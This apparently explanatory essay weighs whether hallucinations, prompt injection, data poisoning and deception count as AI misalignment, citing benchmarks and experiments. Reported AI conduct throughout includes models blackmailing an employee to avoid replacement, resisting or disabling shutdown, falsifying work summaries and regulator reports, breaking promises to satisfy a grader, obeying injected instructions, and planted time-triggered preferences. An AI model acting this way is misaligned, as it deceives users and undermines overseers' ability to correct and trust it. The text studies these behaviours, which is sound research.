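*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes hallucinations as "ordinary errors" and failures of reliability. It places them at the mild end of a spectrum that runs through strategic rule-breaking to lasting malign objectives. But it also defines a system as misaligned whenever its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. Hallucinations easily meet that definition, and the paper attributes models' confident guessing to post-training. Its distinction makes more sense as a ranking of kinds of misalignment by seriousness.

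Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, makes a stronger case for honest error. In a silent commitment failure, a model settles on a wrong answer without first producing any signal that a monitor could detect. Ruddell says this is not misalignment, because the model isn't gaming anything and attempts the task "in good faith". The evidence comes from measuring models' internal activity as they write. Two of the three instruction-following models tested this way gave no warning before a wrong answer. The third, Phi-3-mini, gave a warning 57 tokens (pieces of words) ahead when it always chose the most probable next token. When it chose tokens partly at random, as deployed models often do, the detection rate fell to 34%.

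If nothing inside a model distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one, it is hard to argue that the model knew its answer was wrong. But Ruddell's models were small, with at most seven billion parameters, and a signal could also be missing because the detector was applied to the wrong part of the model. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research that did find signs of uncertainty in models' internal activity. A missing signal also doesn't establish that the model answered in good faith, since a model rewarded in training for every lucky guess might also show no conflict when it guesses.

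The philosopher Leonard Dung takes the opposite view in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023). He calls a system misaligned if it doesn't pursue the goals its designers want it to pursue. On his account, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. A chess program that loses because it plays badly is not misaligned, so Dung tries to rule out a lack of capability in ChatGPT, which in January 2023 would still state that 47 was larger than 64.

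Dung has three main reasons. The behaviour the designers wanted seems no harder than what ChatGPT already does. More capable models sometimes behave worse, because they pick up subtler patterns in human text. And a small change to the prompt, such as asking the model to think step by step, can improve the answer, which suggests that the model already contained the necessary knowledge.

These reasons are stronger for offensive remarks, Dung's other example, than for a birthday the model doesn't know, because no prompt can extract a date that the model never learned. But the designers didn't necessarily want the date, and they would have accepted "I don't know". To answer that way when it should, a model has to tell a guess from a memory, and the early GPT-4 measurements suggest that at least some models can do this to a useful degree.

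Ozy Brennan makes this argument in *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things. Brennan writes that models can say "I don't know" and can work out when they are uncertain, but training rewarded them for "shamelessly guessing". Brennan adds that neural patterns related to lying become active when models hallucinate. If that were generally true, it would be strong evidence that hallucinations are not honest errors, but it is hard to reconcile with the two models in which Ruddell found no warning.

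One objection to calling confabulation misalignment is that the model does exactly what its designers trained it to do. Dung replies that human ratings were only a means, and that the designers' ultimate goal was helpful, honest and harmless text. A reader of Brennan's essay objected that if any departure from ideal behaviour counts, ordinary buggy code is misaligned too. The reader thought the concept was useful because it picked out machines that behave as if actively hostile. This is a fair complaint about CSIS's broad definition. Dung's definition is narrower because it excludes failures of skill, but it requires so little for something to count as a goal that it still covers a lot of behaviour nobody would call hostile.

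### Checking the answer against what the developer wanted

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as cases where a model confidently gives an untrue answer, and treats them as a problem to solve. So a hallucinated birthday is a failure by OpenAI's standard, whichever side is right about the cause.

If the developers gave a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, the model learned what the score rewarded. The developers then made a design mistake, without malice, and fixing it means changing the score. Ruddell is right that such a model isn't cheating on its task, and Dung is right that it has acquired a disposition its designers didn't want. They disagree about whether the word "misalignment" should cover both this kind of disposition and a hostile aim, which is partly a dispute about usage.

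The invented Thursday delivery could also result from a specification fault, such as an instruction from the shop's owner to give every customer a delivery date. In that case, a better training score might not prevent the error.

Even under a well-designed score, a model will give some false answers. If the threshold for answering is 75% confidence, a model that is 80% sure should answer, and it will be wrong one time in five. Those errors are capability failures, because the model lacked the information and took a risk that its developers had approved. The case for misalignment is much stronger when a model answers at 20% confidence after its developers have asked for 75%. Without a set threshold, there is no clear line between an acceptable risk and a bluff.

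The tests from the previous section don't settle whether confabulation is misalignment. Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment requires that the system knowingly cause harm, but a model that guesses a date doesn't know the date is false and has no good reason to think it's true. Repeating the question can also mislead. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays would count mostly as variance, which Hägele and colleagues associate with incoherence, even though the model consistently gave an answer.

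### MASK and the difference between error and lying

Many tests of honesty mostly measure how much a model knows. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate honesty from knowledge. They define lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, intending that someone accept it as true. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else.

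MASK contains 1,500 examples written by people, 1,000 of which are public. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing a press release. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts, the researchers add two related questions to check that the answers are consistent. Another language model then extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. MASK counts a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief expressed in the neutral answers, and an inaccuracy when that belief is false.

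Of the 30 models tested, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models was plainly honest in more than 46%. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that knowledge and honesty are different properties.

MASK's automatic verdicts are reasonably reliable. On 150 examples, they agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its answers matched the verdicts in 83.6% of clear cases. But Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the situations rather than checking for it in each reply, and some prompts directly ask for a falsehood. A model may therefore lie in MASK because it is too obedient, even if it has no aim of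 its own.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, was 96.28%, barely above the 96.13% on Scale AI's *MASK* page in September 2025. Newer models haven't improved steadily, either. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 95.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 89.1%. Later that month, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92%, according to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026).

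These percentages are shares of examples without a lie, including evasive replies and cases where the model had no consistent belief. Those two groups make up about 25–35% of replies on the leaderboard. The blog post *Smarter models lie less*, which also warned that the benchmark was nearing its ceiling, objected that a model could improve its score by becoming more evasive or more inconsistent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The MASK Benchmark* suggested counting only honest statements and lies, which lowers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original score from about 73% to 63%.

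DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in answer to the same neutral question, so MASK would record no belief and therefore no lie. Under this scoring, a model that confabulates whenever it lacks the answer could get a high honesty score. MASK can identify falsehoods that contradict the model's other answers, but it wasn't built to catch guesses.

### Invented reports of work

Suppose the shop's agent tells the customer, "I checked with the courier, and your lamp will arrive on Thursday," but it never contacted the courier. The delivery date may be a guess about something the agent couldn't know. But the claim to have checked is about the agent's own actions, and the text it was working from included a record of them.

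A lack of information is therefore a weaker excuse for an invented report than for a false statement of fact. It still has some force, because an agent may lose track of a long record or misread a garbled reply from another program. An invented report also isn't enough to establish a motive. Reports of finished work usually include a statement that the checks were done, so a model could write one simply because it normally comes next. The model could also have learned that reports of success earn better ratings, or it could be concealing a failure to serve some further aim, though establishing such concealment takes other evidence.

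Developers classify such inventions differently. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 treats fabricated tool results as a form of deception, according to stephenvantran.pages.dev's *GPT‑5.2* (2025). Anthropic calls it "input hallucination" when a model claims to have a tool it lacks or makes up the contents of a missing file. An agent that invents the result of a file search could plausibly fit either category.

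AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives OpenAI's figures on false facts from late 2025. In its reasoning mode, GPT-5.2 made incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases, down from 1.5% for GPT-5.1, but 5.8% of its responses still contained at least one major error. A long response contains many claims, so even a low error rate per claim can leave errors in a fair number of responses.

In its 2026 tests of factual knowledge, Anthropic counted correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and treated an abstention as better than a wrong guess. Another test used questions that rest on a false premise. Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80.0% of the time in April 2026, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

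Models' reports of their own work have changed much more. In June 2026, Anthropic measured how often models summarized their coding work dishonestly. The rate was 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). Dishonest summaries probably include more than wholly invented work, but they at least concern what the model said about its own actions.

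Honest reporting doesn't seem to guarantee fewer factual errors. A commenter in a Hacker News thread on the same *System Card*, Anthropic's technical report on the models, noted that Fable 5 hallucinated more than the earlier Opus 4.8. The two comparisons use different older models, so they don't show that one rate rose as the other fell.

Comparing hallucination rates between companies is even harder, because each company chooses its own questions and grading method. In September 2026, two Stanford researchers said in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra did not always properly explain its evaluations, and gave the company's internal hallucination benchmark as an example.

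## When injected text hijacks an agent, what failed?

Unlike confabulation, prompt injection requires an outsider, who places text in material that a model reads so that the model will follow it as an instruction, as with the white text in the customer's email. A hijacked agent may carry out the injected instruction very well, so it doesn't obviously lack skill. It is harder to tell whether the agent has stopped trying to serve the shop or has a false idea of what the shop wants.

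### Why a model can take an email for an order

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a programmer builds the query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will run it. The standard remedy, a parameterised query, keeps the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database can't run the text as a command.

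*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no enforced separation between instructions and data. The scaffolding joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any email the agent reads into a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can mark each part and train the model to treat the parts differently, but the marks are also input, so they make some continuations less likely without ruling any out. The formula for an agent's next action, π(· | g, τ), has separate places for the goal g and the history τ, but the model receives both in one sequence, so a sentence in τ can act like a new g.

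The agent has to work out which requests in an email the customer is entitled to make. The shop can't solve this by having the agent ignore every request, because it should act on some, such as "Please send the new lamp to my office."

David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be completely preventable. Blocking known phrases won't prevent it, because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction.

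### From a hidden sentence to a failure

David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model whether each candidate's CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV asking for approval even if it doesn't meet the requirements. In the vocabulary of Avizienis and colleagues, the hidden sentence is an external, malicious fault. The vulnerability is the model's tendency to follow instructions in a CV, which existed before this candidate applied. If the model adopts the hidden instruction, the error is that its task has changed from comparing the CV with the requirements to approving the candidate. The failure occurs when the recruiter receives an approval that the CV doesn't merit.

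If the candidate happens to be well qualified, the hijacked model gives the same answer as a fair assessment would. There is then an error but no failure, and a recruiter who looks only at the results won't discover the vulnerability.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew long before language models that outsiders could trick a program into misusing its authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the file, destroying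 the records.

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company, and had no way to specify which it was using. The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy argues that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. As a remedy, Hardy proposed a token called a capability (not in the sense of skill), which both identifies a file and authorises a program to write to it. The compiler would have needed such a token from the user to write the debugging information, and the user wouldn't have had one for the billing file.

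The shop's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the shop's authority to make payments, and it reads text from customers who lack it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can't, on this view, remove the confusion from a model. Engineers can still limit what an agent can do, so that a successful injection causes less harm.

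Tymshare's compiler had no aims to corrupt, so the comparison suggests that a hijacking needn't involve misalignment. But the comparison is inconclusive, because developers train language models to distinguish between the people whose text they read, and some models do this much better than others.

### How often the attacks succeed

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this in four simulated environments: an office workspace with email and a calendar, the messaging program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Together they contain 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger. The researchers paired each task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gave 629 cases.

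In each case, the agent comes across an injected instruction in the material it reads while working on the user's task. A program then checks the accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo reports that attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. But its more detailed experiments found a rate of 47.7% for GPT-4o, which was nearly the most capable of the ten models. In the Slack environment, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time, possibly because attackers controlled much of what the agent read there.

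More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. One goal in the travel environment required two unrelated actions, booking an expensive hotel and emailing out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often completed one but never both. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's whole task, so an agent that is hijacked but incompetent can look secure.

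Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. But for their newest models, Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark grew out of public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on many models and now tries them on new models that are coding, using tools or operating a computer through its screen. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, as the two companies reported it in September 2026.

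| Model | Chance of a success in 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The Claude and Gemini figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1, and the GPT figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Small differences between the companies may not mean much, since the two sets of attacks weren't identical and the models ran with different safeguards. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison had rates between 24% and 53%. Claude Opus 5.5 followed later in September, and its *System Card* reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

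These attacks were written in advance, and an attacker who adapts to the target can succeed far more often. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same 40. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. Adding a safeguard that scans incoming text for injections reduced these rates to 12.80% and 18.21%. Anthropic considers the test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because real attackers don't usually know the exact deployment and may give themselves away by trying repeatedly. Even so, the results support David C's view that training can make injection rarer without creating a boundary.

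The result for Fable 5.1 also shows how hard it can be to locate the fault. A filter intended to prevent misuse in cybersecurity diverted about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every attack that succeeded without the extra safeguard was against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The filter didn't divert requests at random, so Fable 5.1 might have done worse on the ones it never received. But part of the vulnerability lay in how the system chose which model would answer, and a study of Fable 5.1's aims wouldn't have found that.

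### Is the hijacked model misaligned?

One view is that a hijacked agent is not misaligned, because the attacker deceived it about whose instruction it was following. The shop's agent may pay $400 because it mistakes the white text for a message from the shop, as a clerk might act on a forged memo. In that case, it is still aligned by Christiano's definition, since it is trying to do what the shop wants.

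*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) also places the fault outside the model's conduct. It classes prompt injection as a failure of input and context, attributes it to brittle prompts rather than "model behavior", and describes it as independent of the model's quality. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's results, in which the attack success rate ranged from 1% to around 50% depending on the model. The model clearly matters, but the difference could be one of skill, such as recognising forged instructions, so a model that is easy to fool isn't necessarily misaligned.

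AgentDojo provides some evidence that injected text works by deceiving the model. Its main attack pretended to come from the user. Against GPT-4o, a version that named neither the user nor the model succeeded in 45.8% of cases. When the attack got either name wrong, the rate fell to about 23%. A model that obeyed every instruction it read wouldn't be so sensitive to the supposed sender. But a wrong name may instead have made the message look irrelevant, and GPT-4o still obeyed nearly a quarter of the time.

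A second answer is that the model is partly misaligned, because ranking instructions by their source is part of the behaviour that developers specify. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from third parties shouldn't redirect an agent beyond what the user asked for. An agent that knows a customer wrote the sentence but treats it as an order has not learned the ranking properly. It may have no hostile aim, but its dispositions differ from those its developers intended.

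A mistake in arithmetic isn't misalignment, even though developers intend their models to add correctly. Obeying injected text is harder to classify, because the instruction hierarchy concerns whom the model should serve, which is much closer to the question of its aims. This is probably why companies have trouble deciding where the subject belongs. OpenAI reports its attack rates under robustness but teaches models to resist injection as part of "Alignment Values Training". Anthropic reports injection under agentic safety, while its alignment assessment covers how readily a model accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify. Resistance to injected text and caution about claimed authority evidently don't always improve together. Fable 5.1 resisted Gray Swan's injections better than Opus 5 did, but Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same network as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, accepted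 unverified claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

The case for calling the model misaligned is strongest when the model recognises that an instruction is foreign and harmful but obeys it anyway. The shop's agent might note that the white text came from the customer and that paying would lose the shop $360, and then pay. This would meet DeepMind's definition of misalignment, because the agent would knowingly cause harm that its developer didn't intend.

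In one of OpenAI's alignment tests, which comes close to this case, an agent with a browsing task finds a simulated message board that contains instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Sol might have been expected to see that disclosing private information was harmful. But OpenAI's results don't establish whether Sol recognised that the messages came from strangers with no authority over it, so it may have been deceived in some of those samples.

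To tell the three explanations apart, an engineer could stop a copy of the shop's agent just before it pays and question it. The engineer could then repeat the run with the white text clearly labelled as the customer's.

| Observation | Deceived about the source | Ranks sources badly | Obeys knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the sentence? | The shop | The customer | The customer |
| Would the shop want this payment? | Yes | Yes, because the email asked for it | No |
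| With a truthful label on the text | Refunds $40 | Still pays $400 | Still pays $400 |

The repeated run is more reliable than the questions, because a model's answers may not reflect what caused its action. The questions are still needed to distinguish bad ranking from knowing obedience, which look the same in the payment log. Ezell and colleagues lacked such evidence for EchoLeak. Without it, a successful injection is good evidence of a vulnerability but weak evidence of misalignment.

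### When the attack happens during training

An attacker can also plant examples in a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. An injected sentence normally affects an agent only while it remains in the material the agent reads. Poisoned data can change the model's weights, so the effect may last as long as the model does.

Suppose a lamp manufacturer slips examples into the supplier's training data that show agents favouring its products and giving some other reason. The finished agent then suggests a refund when a rival's lamp breaks, but a replacement when one of the manufacturer's own lamps does. Each suggestion looks reasonable, and no customer's email contains an injected instruction. The attacker could also limit the behaviour to certain conditions, such as the weeks before Christmas, so that tests at other times would miss it. Avizienis and colleagues' taxonomy includes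 a similar fault called a logic bomb, which is malicious code that stays dormant until a certain time or event.

For the supplier, the planted examples are an external fault, not checking the data is the vulnerability, and delivering a model it didn't intend to make is the resulting failure. For the shop, the hidden preference is an internal fault in a product it bought.

The cause is an attack, but the result is misalignment by most definitions, which concern what a model tries or tends to do, not how it came to be that way. The agent no longer tries to do what the shop wants, even when nobody is attacking it. Other data poisoning can cause a capability failure instead. If someone plants a false delivery time, for example, the agent may repeat it while doing its best for the shop.

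Developers can also produce an unwanted disposition by accident. During the training of Mythos 5.1, some computer-use exercises rewarded the model for guessing login details. Related behaviour then appeared in exercises that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from future training runs. If an outsider had planted the same exercises, the model would presumably have learned the same habit. Investigators who examined the model might therefore find the misalignment but be unable to tell whether an attack had caused it. To find out, they would need records of where the training material came from.

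In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic includes "deliberately engineered misalignment" in the chapter on misalignment and judges the risk to be low. It acknowledges in the same chapter that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. A planted preference that appears only before Christmas would be an example.

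## When does deception show a goal?

A false statement alone doesn't show that a model has a hidden aim. An agent with a planted preference for one maker's lamps gives customers a false reason for its advice, which helps to hide the preference. But a model without that preference could give the same reason because it misread a record or because training left it with a bad habit.

Suppose the shop's record gives Monday as the delivery date for a new lamp, and a customer writes that they will cancel unless it comes by Friday. The agent replies that the lamp will arrive on Thursday. The agent may have read the wrong line and made an honest mistake. It may have learned to give everyone early dates because customers in training rated such replies highly. Or it may have said Thursday to stop this customer from cancelling.

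Researchers disagree about whether the habit counts as deception. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. The habit probably qualifies, since it is systematic and good ratings are something other than the truth. A survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), defines deception as causing false beliefs that benefit the system, a definition drawn from research on animal signals. Biologists say that a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds, although the fly plans nothing. Broad definitions like these are useful for estimating harm, but they aren't much help in identifying goals.

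### A definition that includes intention

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors, has a stricter definition, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate. A speaker S deceives a listener T about a claim φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

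Here, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ was false. In the shop example, φ is "the lamp will arrive on Thursday". The customer believes φ because they keep the order but would have cancelled it had they learned the real date. The agent that misread the record also believes φ, so it isn't deceiving anyone.

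S can meet the third condition without thinking that φ is false. For example, an agent that has no delivery date but says Thursday to save the sale meets it. Some confabulations could therefore be deception, depending on why the model guessed.

### Would the agent still say it?

The first condition depends on what "intentionally" means. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy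 the car, even though he knew he would.

Now suppose the shop's agent acts as if a kept order were worth 2 points to it and a true answer 1 point.

| Reply | If the true date loses the order | If the customer will keep the order anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday (false) | 2 | 2 |
| Monday (true) | 1 | 3 |

When the order is at stake, the agent lies and says Thursday, which scores 2. If the order were guaranteed, saying Monday would score 3. Since that is at least as good as the score for lying, the agent intended the customer to keep the order. The scores match those in a small war game used by Sahbane and colleagues, in which a weak player defends its position to look strong and avoid an attack.

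An engineer could run this test by having the customer write that they will keep the lamp whenever it comes. An agent that lied to save the sale should now say Monday. An agent that names early dates out of habit or misread the record will still say Thursday.

The test can miss intentional deception, though. If the agent places no value on answering truthfully, the true and false replies both score 2 points once the order is safe, so it has no reason to change its answer. The engineer would see the same lie twice and might conclude that the agent lies out of habit. Ward and colleagues prove that behaviour reveals intention only for an agent that always chooses optimally and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so, and language models are not that reliable.

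The test can also suggest an intention that isn't there. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, when Ward and colleagues asked it to, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had wanted to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, it hadn't recognised the recipe until the added sentence mentioned C-4. The shop's engineer has a similar problem, because a customer who doesn't mind waiting may get a franker answer for some unrelated reason.

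Even a clear result doesn't show where the aim came from. In another demonstration, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It kept dropping hints until the user said the word and then stopped, so it intended the user to say it, but only because the researchers had asked for that. If the shop's owner had told the agent never to lose an order, the agent might likewise have given the false date to follow that instruction. To show that a goal is the model's own, an experiment has to rule out the instructions as its source.

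### Blackmail in a staged company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) had models act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave them an objective to pursue. From the company's email, the model learned that an employee who might get in its way was having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee. The threat of being replaced was sometimes enough to make them do this, and warnings in the instructions did not reliably prevent it. Like cases of deception, the experiment raised the question of whether the models had goals of their own, though blackmail needn't involve a false belief.

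In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) think that experiments like this one can't answer the question. They compare research on AI scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs.

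Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in words such as "pretending" that the results don't justify. In one anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and claimed to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

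Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The study therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

Summerfield and colleagues' most far-reaching objection is that a language model has no single character. It can play many, as an actor can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. This is a serious objection to the blackmail study, because its scenario of a threatened AI finding a compromising email resembles a film plot, and the model may have been playing a part. The objection would be weaker if the same disposition appeared in many unrelated settings. The researchers don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they want better experiments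 because they take the danger seriously.

### Why models avoided being shut down

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the kind of controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown command to finish a set of maths problems. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team built different versions of a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each.

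| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team counted Gemini as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work. In the second version, whenever it failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress.

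The last version is close to the test Ward and colleagues propose. Once Gemini had handed in its answers, it no longer resisted, which suggests that it had wanted to stay on only to finish. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it expected to be wiped and replaced, but Gemini never resisted in that case. Google DeepMind concluded that the original behaviour was closer to an accident caused by unclear instructions than to misalignment, though it didn't rule out a mild preference for survival. Gemini also often suspected that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

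Unclear instructions don't seem to explain every model's behaviour. Palisade's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Stricter instructions mostly reduced shutdown resistance, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. DeepMind found that its own wording worked better than Palisade's, but didn't test it on Grok 4.

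A commenter on DeepMind's post thought the team had overlooked the worrying part, which was that the models worked out for themselves that a shutdown would get in the way of their task. The same reasoning applies to almost any task. A clear instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. Another commenter replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one particular task is different from a general drive to survive, and that the experiment provides little evidence of such a drive. The two largely agree about what the models did but disagree about whether this kind of reasoning will become more dangerous as tasks get longer, which the experiment wasn't designed to test.

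Later studies have had mixed results. Fortune (2026) reported in April that another Google DeepMind team had found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once it removed prompt language stressing the importance of the goal. Businesses rarely use such language. University of California researchers also left it out, but Gemini 3 Flash still disabled a shutdown mechanism to protect another model with which it had a good history. According to a second Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggested that models may be copying the way humans protect one another, or that there may be "something resembling AI solidarity". If the models are copying humans, the actor comparison still fits quite well.

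### Does the model serve the user or the grader?

Another way to look for a goal is to change what a model believes and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether models try to satisfy people or the grader, the automatic process that scores their answers in training. These goals are hard to tell apart because the grader usually rewards what people want.

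Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. According to one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the preferences. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preferences.

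Putting the claims in a prompt would have been simpler, but a model might disbelieve them or treat them as a test. The documents also had to describe a conflict between what the grader scores highly and what someone else wants, because a model that learns only what the grader scores highly may reasonably assume that users like it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

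They then gave the model a choice between honesty and success. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it finish its coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

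In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version therefore usually did what it thought the grader wanted, against its developer's supposed wishes. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

This experiment meets several of the chimpanzee paper's requirements, with a hypothesis, a matched comparison and about 300 runs per condition. It also partly answers the actor objection, because both copies faced the same scene and differed only in what they had learned from the documents. But the documents about honesty described situations much like the test, so they may have supplied part of a script.

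The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. They also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught them to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in one model, up from 33 in the original, and 15 in the other, up from 2.

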